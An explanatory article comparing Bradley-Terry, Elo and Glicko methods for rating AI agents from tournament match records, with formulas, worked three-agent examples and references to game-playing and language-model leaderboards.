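# Rating AI agents from tournament matches: Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko and expected win rates compared

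## Agent tournaments, match records and the rating scale

An agent tournament is a competition between computer programs, most often at a game, to find out which program plays best. An agent is any program that plays matches, such as a neural network that learned by playing copies of itself, a search program that looks some moves ahead, or a large language model with code that describes the position to it and passes on its move. A match is a single game that ends in a win or a draw. When there are thousands of matches, the organisers summarise the results as one number per agent, called a rating, and rank the agents by it.

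The practice comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, began in 1959 to build a rating system from statistical theory, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) wrote that a proper system should list players in the probable order of their strength, including players who have never met, and estimate how much stronger one is than another. He expected it to work for any pairwise competition between individuals or teams.

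Programs play far more games than people do. Elo thought a chess player needed at least thirty games for a rating that deserved reasonable confidence. In the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition for programs that fight Pokémon battles, the entrants played 35,000 battles in a two-week qualifying stage, after about 75,000 in practice (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026, *The PokeAgent Challenge*). In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens and had fifty of them play 612,500 games in one stage of the evaluation, or 24,500 games per agent. The whole evaluation ran to 1,326,300 games.

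Language models play fewer matches because each move takes time and costs money. Ananda Kumar had two of them play 200 games against each opponent, while his best trained agents had played each other 2,000 times. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 147,015 matches between 39 language models across ten games at $1.44 million.

### From matches to a table of wins

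A tournament produces a match record, which lists who played whom, in what order, and who won. For most purposes, people sum it into a table with a row and a column for every agent, where each cell holds the number of times the row agent beat the column agent. A draw usually counts as half a win for each side, as in chess. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so Ananda Kumar's 612,500 games, 500 for each pair, reduce to 1,225 win counts.

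Summing the results discards some information, including who moved first. In Exploding Kittens, the first mover won 63.4% of those 612,500 games, so Ananda Kumar had each agent in a pair move first in exactly half of their games. Google DeepMind and Kaggle did the same on Game Arena, their platform for matches between language models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every pair of models play forty games of chess, twenty with each colour.

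The schedule is the number of matches that each pair of agents plays. In a round robin, every pair plays the same number. Game Arena's chess event used this format, as did the StarCraft tournament in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), where each pair of 62 programs, fifty of them written by language models, met six times. A round robin of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the number of matches grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while McPheeters's 62 programs form 1,891.

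A ladder instead pairs whoever happens to be online, with no set schedule. The PokéAgent qualifier was a ladder on a server that the organisers ran only for AI agents, and they kept their own baseline agents playing so that entrants would find opponents at quiet hours. Even so, some of the top entrants met too rarely for Karten and colleagues to report a win rate between them. On ladders for human players, a much smaller share of the possible pairs meet. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players of an online strategy game. Those players could form about 107 million pairs, so more than 99.8% of the pairs never met.

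Raw win rates are comparable in a round robin, where every agent faces the same opponents apart from itself, but not on a ladder, where the opposition varies. The AI in the Generals.io study won 82.5% of its 1,147 games, but only 69.6% of those against humans rated 100 or higher. If it had faced more of these stronger players, its overall win rate would have been lower with the same quality of play. The main advantage of a rating over a win rate is that it corrects for the strength of the opposition.

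Some schedules fall between the two. Plomecka and colleagues start every pair with the same quota of matches and cut the quota once the order of the two models looks settled. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6% of their quota, and pairs 500 or more points apart played only 15.5%. This took 147,015 matches, where equal quotas would have taken 384,200. As a result, the cells of their table are based on very different numbers of matches.

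Summing the results also discards the order of the matches. This loses no useful information if the agents are frozen, because a frozen agent is the same program in every match, so an early result is as good evidence about it as a late one. The agent may still play at random or remember earlier hands within a match, as long as it starts every match the same. Plomecka and colleagues rate language models whose weights are fixed, and if someone changes the surrounding code, the changed version enters as a new contestant. They contrast this with the rating systems of human gaming sites, which have to follow people who improve and decline and who play when they like.

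Some agents do change, though. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task as human contestants in a yearly programming competition at Tsinghua University, which is to write a program that plays a game and repeatedly revise it after watching it play. On a game called *Dorado*, the model GLM-5.3 brought its program from 41st place to 2nd among the human entries over sixteen full evaluations. Some revisions made the program worse, including two that dropped it to 46th and 43rd. A single rating for "GLM-5.3's program" over the whole period would describe none of the versions. Yang and colleagues therefore freeze each version the model submits and rate it separately against a pool of archived human programs whose ratings are fixed. The PokéAgent organisers used a cruder method during practice, letting each team open as many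 usernames as it liked so that a revised agent could start again with a clean rating. In the qualifier each team had one username, and Karten and colleagues treat the agents there as fixed.

### The rating scale

Nearly all of these tournaments print their ratings on the scale that Elo devised for chess, whichever method produced the numbers. If agent $i$ has rating $R_i$ and agent $j$ has rating $R_j$, the expected score of $i$ against $j$ is

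$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. An expected score of 0.75 can therefore mean 75 wins and 25 losses in a hundred matches, or 50 wins and 50 draws. In games without draws, it is the win probability.

The formula is easier to grasp as a statement about odds. Write $p$ for the expected score. Rearranging gives $p/(1-p) = 10^{(R_i - R_j)/400}$, so every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten. A lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Taking logarithms yields the inverse, which turns a score back into a rating difference:

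$$R_i - R_j = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Score | Odds | Rating difference by the formula | FIDE's official table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 70 | 72 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 | 193 |
| 91% | about 10 to 1 | 402 | 383 |

The last column comes from the current FIDE regulations (2023). It differs slightly from the formula's values because Elo computed his table by assuming that a player's day-to-day performances follow a normal distribution. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which is almost the same in the middle but allows more upsets at the extremes. The choice hardly matters up to a score of 75%, and agent tournaments almost always use the logistic version.

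Converting between win rates and rating points makes the size of an advantage easier to judge. The 63.4% win rate for moving first in Exploding Kittens is equivalent to about 95 points between equal players. At the top of the ten-game ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which amounts to only 59 wins in 100.

If one agent wins every match, no finite rating difference is large enough to fit the result, because $p/(1-p)$ requires a division by zero. FIDE (2021) calls the difference indeterminate in that case and enters a notional 800 points in its table. With human players this is a minor problem that more games will usually solve. In a field that runs from a random player to a strong trained agent, a few hundred matches may not produce a single upset.

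The expected-score formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no expected score, so match results cannot determine where zero should be. Elo compared his scale to temperature scales, whose fixed points also have to be chosen, and wrote that "it is only differences on the scale that have real significance". He placed a strong club player at 2000 because American chess players were used to such numbers. The scale's width of 400 points is also a convention.

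Agent tournaments fix their rating scales at different points. Ananda Kumar centres the ratings on 1200, and *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between language models' designs, centres them on 1000. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest rating to 0. Plomecka and colleagues do the same for a single snapshot, but when new models join, they hold the average rating of a group of unchanged older models fixed, because otherwise one very weak newcomer would raise every other model's rating.

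Ratings from two tournaments therefore cannot be compared directly. GPT-5.2 has 933 points in the chess ranking of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues and 177 in the ten-game ranking of Plomecka and colleagues. The gap comes from the different zero points, games and opponents, not from a change in GPT-5.2. Within the chess ranking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has 1325 points, 392 more than GPT-5.2, so it should score about 90% against GPT-5.2.

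### Three agents that do not quite add up

Take three frozen agents, A, B and C, that play a round robin of 100 matches per pair, without draws. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 75 times. The match record has 300 lines, and its table of wins is small:

| | against A | against B | against C | Total wins (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 110 |
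| C | 25 | 30 | – | 55 |

A is best and C is worst, both by total wins and in every pairing. Converting each pair separately with the inverse formula puts A 70 points above B, B 147 points above C, and A 191 points above C. But the first two gaps imply that A should be 217 points above C (218 if added before rounding), not 191.

Rating differences add, so odds multiply. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Their product is 3.5, which corresponds to an expected 78 or so wins for A in 100 matches against C, compared with the 75 that A won.

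Leaving out a different pairing moves the error to that pairing. If the ratings are fitted only to the two results against C, with C at zero, A is rated 191 and B 147. The 44-point difference predicts 56 wins for A against B, but A won 60. Three agents have only two independent rating differences, and the tournament provides three measurements, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three unless they happen to agree.

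The discrepancy of three wins could be luck. An agent whose true chance is 75% will often win 71 or 79 matches out of 100, so we should expect a discrepancy this size even if a single scale describes A, B and C perfectly. It could also be real, for example if C's style gives A slightly more trouble than it gives B. A hundred matches per pair are far too few to tell.

When ratings can't match every head-to-head record exactly, the choice of method determines how the error is spread. Bradley-Terry chooses all the ratings together to make the whole match record as probable as possible. Elo starts every agent at the same number and adjusts two ratings slightly after each match, so the result depends on the order of play. Glicko adds an error bar to that running score, and an expected win rate restates the score as the chance of beating a typical opponent. With three agents, the methods will give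 similar results, but with larger fields they can differ. Karten and colleagues ran four such methods on more than 1.6 million matches and got the same top three but different orders further down. Among Ananda Kumar's fifty agents, one won the most games and another beat the most opponents.

For real agents, no outside measurement can settle such a disagreement. An agent's strength shows only in its results, and each method converts those results into ratings differently. Anyone who calls one rating inaccurate is therefore comparing it with another rating they have chosen to believe.

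## The case for Bradley-Terry

Karten and colleagues observe that most organisers who rank language models by head-to-head results rely on a Bradley-Terry fit, and they made one the main rating of the PokéAgent Challenge. The model is older than Elo's system. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The case for it is that when agents are frozen and the whole match record is available, fitting all the matches at once makes better use of them than updating a score after each match.

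### The model and the equation behind the fit

The model gives each agent $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

An agent of strength 3 therefore beats an agent of strength 1 three times in four. With $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$, the Bradley-Terry win probability is the expected-score formula of the Elo scale. Given the same two ratings, Bradley-Terry and Elo make the same prediction for a match, but they differ in how they calculate ratings from match results.

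Statisticians call the Bradley-Terry kind of fit, which makes the whole match record as probable as possible, batch maximum likelihood. Suppose A has a 75% chance against B, and the record shows two wins for A and then a loss. The model gives that record a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 14%. A longer record adds one factor per match. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which a win by $i$ over $j$ contributes $\ln\gamma_i - \ln(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Let $W_i$ be the total wins of agent $i$ and $N_{ij}$ the number of matches between $i$ and $j$. Collecting terms gives the log-likelihood

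$$\ln L = \sum_i W_i \ln \gamma_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} N_{ij} \ln(\gamma_i + \gamma_j).$$

A draw enters as half a win for each side.

To find the peak, differentiate with respect to $\ln\gamma_i$ and set the result to zero:

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for agent $i$ against the opponents it faced. The best-fitting ratings therefore make every agent's expected wins equal its actual wins. If an agent has won more often than its rating predicts, a higher rating makes the record more probable. The log-likelihood is concave in the ratings, so it has only one peak, and any method that steadily increases it will reach the same answer.

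### Fitting A, B and C

In the three-agent round robin of the previous section, A won 135 of its 200 matches, B won 110 and C won 55. The equation has no closed-form solution, but it rearranges into a rule for improving a guess:

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

Zermelo already had this rule. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, derives it as a minorization-maximization (MM) algorithm, a connection he had made with Lange and Yang in 2000. Each round replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current guess and lies below it everywhere else. This function splits into a separate piece for each agent, so its peak is easy to find. Moving to that peak can never lower the log-likelihood, because the function lies below it.

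All three strengths start at 1. Each agent's denominator is then 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, so the first round sets A to 135/100 = 1.35, B to 1.10 and C to 0.55. In the second round, A's new strength is 135 / (100/2.45 + 100/1.90) = 1.445, and the same formula gives the new strengths of B and C.

| Round | A | B | C | A above B (points) | B above C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
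| 1 | 1.350 | 1.100 | 0.550 | 36 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.445 | 1.085 | 0.486 | 50 | 140 |
| 3 | 1.478 | 1.066 | 0.476 | 57 | 140 |
| 5 | 1.498 | 1.052 | 0.473 | 61 | 139 |
| 8 | 1.503 | 1.048 | 0.473 | 63 | 138 |

Further rounds don't change the ratings at this precision. A ends 63 points above B and 201 above C. These ratings predict 58.9 wins for A over B, 68.9 for B over C and 76.1 for A over C. The actual counts were 60, 70 and 75. Each agent's expected total matches its actual total; A's, for example, is 58.9 + 76.1 = 135. Each pairing is off by 1.1 wins, because the fit divides the discrepancy of about three wins equally among the three pairings.

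Larger fields can need hundreds of rounds, but faster rules exist. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, regrouped the terms of the same equation to get a rule that reaches the same ratings, sometimes over a hundred times faster. Applied to A, B and C one agent at a time, it reaches 62 and 139 points in three rounds, while the table's version takes six. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's idea to contests with more than two sides and reports speed-ups of 5 to 400 times in tests.

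### Match order, round robins and ladders

The order of the matches cannot affect a Bradley-Terry rating. The likelihood is a product with one factor per match, so it is the same in any order. The formula for $\ln L$ contains only win totals and match counts.

In a full round robin, Bradley-Terry ranks agents in the same order as their win rates. Suppose every pair plays $n$ matches and agent $i$ has a higher fitted strength than agent $k$. Then $i$ has a better predicted chance than $k$ against every third agent, and a predicted chance above one half against $k$. So $i$ has more expected wins than $k$, and because expected wins equal actual wins in a Bradley-Terry fit, $i$ won more matches. By the same reasoning, agents with equal strengths have equal wins. Ananda Kumar's fifty Exploding Kittens agents played 500 matches per pair, so a Bradley-Terry fit has to rank the agent with the most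 wins first, ahead of the one that beat the most opponents.

The organiser of a round robin could therefore get the same ranking by counting wins. The fit adds the distances between agents, on a scale that converts to win probabilities. On a ladder, it can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins and plays only C, winning 75 of 100 matches. D now has the best win rate, 75% against A's 67.5%. The equation for D involves only its matches with C, so the fit rates D 191 points above C. That is 10 points below A, whose lower win rate came partly from matches against B, a stronger opponent than C.

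### Undefeated agents and separate fields

Bradley-Terry cannot give a finite rating to an agent that won every match. The model always puts an agent's chance of winning below 100%, so an undefeated agent's expected wins fall short of its actual wins at any finite rating, and the fit raises its rating without limit. Likewise, the rating of an agent that lost every match falls without limit. The same problem arises when converting a 100% win rate in a single pairing into a points difference.

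Hunter takes the exact condition from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. For every way of splitting the agents into two groups, some agent in each group must have beaten some agent in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every agent to every other. Hunter fitted a version of the model for races with many entrants to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered, and he had to remove them for a fit to exist.

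The match record also gives no basis for comparing two groups of agents that never played each other, because adding 500 points to every rating in one group changes no prediction about any match that took place. Partly for this reason, Karten and colleagues kept their baseline agents on the PokéAgent server as shared opponents for all entrants.

The usual remedy for perfect records is to add a little invented evidence. Newman assumes that, before any match, an agent's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving every agent one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average player. Other organisers add a single virtual draw, which counts as half a win and half a loss, or subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood that grows with each rating's distance from the average. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry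 and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) uses such a penalty to make sure that the solution is unique.

With a few hundred matches per agent and some upsets, these additions barely move the ratings, but an undefeated agent's rating depends heavily on them. Suppose an agent has won all 100 of its matches against an average opponent whose rating is fixed. Adding one virtual draw makes its record 100.5 to 0.5, which puts it 921 points above average. Adding one virtual win and one virtual loss makes its record 101 to 1, which puts it 802 points above average. The difference of about 120 points comes entirely from the organiser's choice of remedy and is not a measured difference in strength.

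If the invented evidence is very weak, the fit can take arbitrarily many iterations to converge, as Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) proved in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*. When two groups have never played each other, the invented evidence produces ratings but adds no information about how the groups compare. It pulls each group towards the same imaginary average player, which amounts to assuming that the groups are about equally good.

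### How precise the ratings are

The same likelihood also gives each rating an error bar. The sharper the peak of the log-likelihood, the more a small change in a rating lowers the probability of the match record, and the smaller the error bar. With ratings expressed as $\ln\gamma$, one match between agents $i$ and $j$ adds $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ to the sharpness of the peak. An even match adds 1/4, the most that any match can.

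Consider an agent that plays $n$ even matches against opponents whose ratings are already known exactly. The total sharpness is $n/4$, and the standard error is one over its square root, or $2/\sqrt{n}$. One unit of $\ln\gamma$ is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points on the Elo scale, so

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}.$$

When opponents are evenly matched, the standard error of an agent's rating is 22 points after 250 matches, the minimum in the PokéAgent Challenge, and 3.5 points after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many matches. If the agent wins 90% of the time, each match adds only 0.09 to the Fisher information, compared with 0.25 for an even match, and the standard error rises to about 579/√n.

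The formula gives a lower limit on the standard error, because real opponents have uncertain ratings too. For a whole field, statisticians compute the Hessian, a matrix that measures the sharpness of the likelihood's peak in every direction, and invert it. For A, B and C, this gives a standard error of about 30 points for A's lead over B, so the 63-point lead is only about two standard errors. If A and B had played each other 100 times and nobody had played C, the standard error would be about 35 points. The fit to all the matches has a smaller error because it also uses the matches against C, which carry some information about A and B.

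Hunter cautions against reading these figures as the true spread of the estimate, because there is always some chance that an agent wins or loses every match, which makes the estimate infinite. That chance is negligible for an agent with hundreds of close matches. But a strong trained agent that meets only weak programs could realistically win every match, so its error bar means little. Many organisers also estimate the spread with the bootstrap, which refits the ratings to random resamples of the matches.

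### Why organisers chose it

Current practice in ranking language models comes largely from a change in how the research group LMSYS rated models on Chatbot Arena, its website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Each vote serves as a match. The first leaderboard, published in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used online Elo. Seven months later, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry and reported "significantly more stable ratings".

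Arena, as the platform is now called, explained the change. Its Elo ratings had varied considerably, so the team looked for a K-factor, the most points that one match can move an Elo rating, that would keep the ratings stable and still let new models rise quickly. It ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting Elo ratings. The combined ratings were stable, but their error bars were too wide. The team also pointed to two differences from chess. It had every vote on its own servers, so it did not need a method that players around the world could apply separately, and most of the models were frozen, so it had no reason to give recent votes more weight.

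Arena found that the average ratings from both methods were very similar and the ranking was almost the same. This is expected, because averaging Elo over many shuffles removes the influence of match order, which doesn't affect Bradley-Terry ratings. The switch improved the error bars, which became visibly wider for new models with few votes.

The later *GenAI Arena*, where people vote on generated images and videos, also adopted Bradley-Terry, because the order of the votes significantly affects an Elo rating. Its developers, Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), argue that online Elo might suit human competitors with fewer than a hundred contests a year, but an arena for models collects thousands of votes of uncertain quality.

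Karten and colleagues, who ran their agent tournament on the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown, note that online ratings such as Showdown's Elo and Glicko serve a very large population of human players whose skills change and who seldom play each other. Their own pool of agents was small, the agents played each other often, and each agent stayed fixed during the evaluation. They called Showdown's version of Elo "too noisy for our purposes" and fitted what they call Full-History Bradley-Terry (FH-BT) to all of an agent's battles, with bootstrap error bars.

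Plomecka and colleagues, who run the ten-game ranking on Kaggle's Game Arena, use Bradley-Terry mainly because pinned model versions have fixed parameters, but also because its likelihood lets them weight matches. Their data include 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, so in an unweighted fit poker would count more than three times as much as chess. They divide the weight of each match by the number of matches in its game, which gives all ten games equal influence on the ratings. In a batch fit, this only means adding up weighted wins instead of plain ones.

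*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 social games, including bluffing and hidden-role games. The paper gives three reasons for using Bradley-Terry rather than online Elo: Bradley-Terry ratings do not depend on the order of the episodes, an online score would not settle with only six episodes per pair in each game, and Bradley-Terry is the standard method for ranking language models.

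Their point about order is the strongest, because it follows from the mathematics and holds for any set of agents that don't change. The point about small samples is true but can mislead, because a model that plays 54 matches against equally strong opponents still has a standard error of about 47 points under the best possible fit. He and colleagues add a strong penalty, so their ratings for single games stay close to the starting value of 1000. Using the standard method helps readers compare leaderboards, but its being standard is weak evidence that it is right. Jiang and colleagues likewise cite Chatbot Arena, whose research paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), builds on the Bradley-Terry model. The agreement among these projects therefore reflects, in part, the choice LMSYS made in 2023.

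### The cost of refitting

A Bradley-Terry rating has no simple update after a match, so the organiser has to keep the whole table of results and fit it again. This mattered when people calculated ratings by hand, but it matters little now. The work in one MM round depends on how many pairs have met, not on how many matches they played, so a round takes no more work for a million matches among fifty agents than for a thousand spread over the same pairs. Hunter's fit of racing results for 83 drivers took 26 rounds and about 220,000 arithmetic operations. The Game Arena scheduler, which decides which models should play next, refits its Bradley-Terry model about every four minutes for each game.

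Adding a new agent also doesn't require replaying old matches. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a contest in which coding agents plant bugs for each other to repair, ran a full round robin among ten entrants, then added Gemini 3.1 Pro with only five matches and kept all 45 earlier results. The new agent drew one match, lost four and finished last. But five matches are too few for a precise rating. Even if all five had been close, the formula above would give a standard error of 155 points.

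An agent's rating can also change when it hasn't played, which is more awkward for a public leaderboard. In the ladder example, D has played only C. If C then wins a run of matches against B, C's rating rises, and D's rises with it, because beating C now counts for more. The change is correct as inference, since the matches are new evidence about C, but entrants may find it hard to accept.

### Agents that change

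The strongest objection is that a batch fit averages over any change in the agent. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its first 500 matches against an average field, then improves and wins 60% of the next 500. The fit rates it as exactly average, although the early version was about 70 points below average and the late version about 70 points above.

Bradley-Terry assumes that players stay the same, so Chatbot Arena separated the March and June versions of GPT-4 when it adopted the method. OpenAI's service had switched from the March version to the June version in June 2023, and Arena had been counting votes for both as votes for one model. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts 57 wins in 100 for the older one. Arena's users might have changed over the summer, or the March version might have benefited from never facing the newest models,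 so Arena put that version back online to collect more votes.

Splitting an agent into versions works well when the organiser knows about the change. But Arena warns that companies can alter a hosted model without notice, and then the organiser doesn't know where to split. An online score has an advantage in that case because it follows the agent as it changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that an online score never converges, which is both its benefit and its drawback. A batch fit, by contrast, settles on the true strength if a fixed one exists.

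The PokéAgent organisers took account of this by giving the top two qualifying places to the leaders by Elo and the next six to the leaders by FH-BT, which they considered more accurate. They thought FH-BT, a batch fit, was a poor incentive for teams that were still improving, whereas Elo allowed a late comeback because a team could raise its score whatever its earlier results. Elo also let teams qualify if their agents were too expensive to run for the 250 battles that FH-BT required.

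### One strength per agent

The model also assumes that a single number describes how an agent does against everyone. The fit alone can't show when this assumption fails, because the likelihood depends on the results only through each agent's win total, so very different tables can produce identical ratings. If the earlier results were changed so that A won only 45 of 100 matches against B but 90 against C, and B won 55 against C, the totals would still be 135, 110 and 55. A would still be rated 63 points above B, despite losing to B more often than not. The model would also assign the same probability to the whole record.

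The misfit shows up only in the individual pairings. The ratings predict 59 wins for A over B, but A won 45, nearly three standard errors fewer. Readers can make this check if the organiser publishes the table of wins next to the ratings. Plomecka and colleagues list the assumption of a single transitive strength among the limitations of their leaderboard.

Some failures of the Bradley-Terry model are easy to fix. Where moving first is an advantage, Hunter describes a version with one more parameter, which multiplies the strength of the side that moves first. In Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens matches, that multiplier would be about 1.7 between equal agents. Where agents are good at different things, the organiser can fit the model separately to each part of the record, such as a game or a role, as He and colleagues do. This shows differences that the overall rating leaves out. Qwen3-1.7B,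 the smallest model in *SocialGym*, comes last overall but first in three of the games. In the hidden-role game Resistance, GPT-5-mini is rated 1296 when it plays the loyal side and 1076 when it plays the spies.

Extra parameters of this kind cannot describe a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Online Elo and Glicko can't either, because they also give each agent one rating and predict results from the difference, so cycles are no reason to prefer them to a Bradley-Terry fit.

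## The case for Elo

Online Elo needs no record of earlier matches, and old results gradually lose their influence on its ratings. As a result, though, an agent's rating keeps fluctuating even if the agent never changes.

### The update rule

Suppose agent $i$ scores $S$ against agent $j$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the ratings before the match gave $i$ an expected score of $E_{ij}$. The update is

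$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S - E_{ij}), \qquad R_j \leftarrow R_j - K(S - E_{ij}).$$

With the K-factor $K$ set to 40, the winner of a match between equally rated agents takes 20 points from the loser. An agent rated 400 points above its opponent gains 3.6 points if it wins and loses 36.4 if it loses.

Let A, B and C from the earlier round robin start at 1000 points and play three matches with $K = 40$. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an upset that happened in 25 of C's 100 matches against A. The table gives their ratings after each match, with the results in one order and then in reverse.

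| Order of results | After match 1 | After match 2 | After match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1020, 980, 1000 | 1020, 1001, 979 | 998, 1001, 1001 |
| C beats A, B beats C, A beats B | 980, 1000, 1020 | 980, 1021, 999 | 1002, 999, 999 |

A finishes last in the first order and first in the second. A Bradley-Terry fit rates all three equally, because each won once and lost once.

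The gap here is only a few points, but it grows when wins and losses come in streaks. Suppose A beat B in 60 of their 100 matches. A would finish roughly 450 points behind B if all 60 wins came first, and roughly 540 points ahead if all 40 losses came first. A batch fit puts A 70 points ahead in either order. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour written by language models, calls this effect "late-winner bias".

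### One gradient step per match

The update rule looks like common sense, but it also follows from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Write $\theta_i = R_i/173.7$ for the rating in natural units. The log-likelihood of a single match is

$$\ell = S \ln E_{ij} + (1 - S)\ln(1 - E_{ij}),$$

and its derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ is exactly $S - E_{ij}$. Stochastic gradient ascent climbs a sum by stepping uphill on one term at a time. With a step of size $\eta$, it changes $\theta_i$ by $\eta(S - E_{ij})$. Multiplying by 173.7 gives the Elo update, with $K = 173.7\,\eta$, so $K = 40$ is a step of 0.23.

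In *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, Szczecinski (2026) shows that this equivalence is exact only when the expected score follows the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo used in 1978, the update is an approximate gradient step, which Szczecinski considers close enough in practice.

The sum of $S - E_{ij}$ over all of an agent's matches is its actual wins minus its expected wins. The Bradley-Terry ratings make that difference zero, so at those ratings the Elo steps cancel on average. Online Elo is therefore pulled towards the same ratings as the batch fit. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that there is exactly one set of ratings at which the steps cancel on average, even when a single strength per agent is the wrong model.

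### Noise that never dies out

An agent with a perfectly accurate rating still gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses, but these changes cancel out on average.

To find out how large the resulting noise is, take an agent whose opponents have accurate ratings, and suppose its own rating is $x$ points too high. Its true chance in the next match is $p$, and the formula overestimates that chance by about $x\,p(1-p)/173.7$. So the match removes, on average, a fraction $K p(1-p)/173.7$ of the error. It also adds a random amount with variance $K^2 p(1-p)$. For small steps, the variance $V$ stops changing when the two effects balance:

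$$\frac{2Kp(1-p)}{173.7}\,V = K^2 p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{173.7}{2}K \approx 86.9\,K.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, so the standard deviation of the Elo rating is the same for close and lopsided matches. At $K = 40$ it is 59 points. A batch fit has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ even matches, so it reaches the same precision after 35 matches. An Elo rating at $K = 40$ would be no more precise than that even after 10,000 matches.

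| $K$ | Standard deviation (points) | Even matches for the same precision in a batch fit | Even matches needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 32 | 53 | 43 | 15 |
| 20 | 42 | 69 | 24 |
| 10 | 29 | 139 | 48 |
| 4 | 19 | 347 | 120 |

The last two columns move together. A rating that reacts quickly also forgets quickly, and a rating based on few matches is imprecise.

The gap between two agents' ratings has twice the variance of a single rating, because both ratings are noisy. At $K = 40$ the standard deviation of the gap is about 83 points. In the batch fit, A was 63 points above B. If that is the true difference, B will be ahead of A on the Elo table more than a fifth of the time.

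Mathematicians have proved much of this without the small-step approximation. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) shows that the ratings approach a fixed probability distribution exponentially fast, and that this distribution concentrates at the true ratings only as $K$ goes to zero. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that the variance is at most proportional to the step size.

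They also show that the ratings are biased, although the predicted win chances are right on average. The expected score curve flattens as a lead grows, so overestimating a lead raises the predicted chance by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The average lead therefore has to be too wide for the predictions to average out correctly. For two agents 200 points apart and $K = 40$, the average Elo lead is about 210. Szczecinski recommends correcting for this by using a slightly wider scale to predict matches than to update ratings.

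Ratings on a public ladder can be noisy. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that played 75 best-of-three sets of a two-against-two format on Pokémon Showdown, starting from a fresh account. Its rating climbed from 1000 to a peak of 1492, which put it among the format's top 500 players, but it fell out of the top 500 within ten sets and finished at 1376. The peak is about two standard deviations above the final rating, roughly what noise alone would produce in a run of that length. The developers reported the 1350 to 1400 range that the rating kept returning to, rather than the peak.

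### Pokémon Showdown's rules

Pokémon Showdown varies the K-factor with a player's rating and, below 1100, with the result of the match. According to its *How the ladder works*, every account starts at 1000, the minimum rating. At 1000, $K$ is 80 after a win and 20 after a loss, and both values move steadily to 50 as the rating approaches 1100. $K$ is 50 for ratings from 1100 to 1299 and 40 from 1300 upwards.

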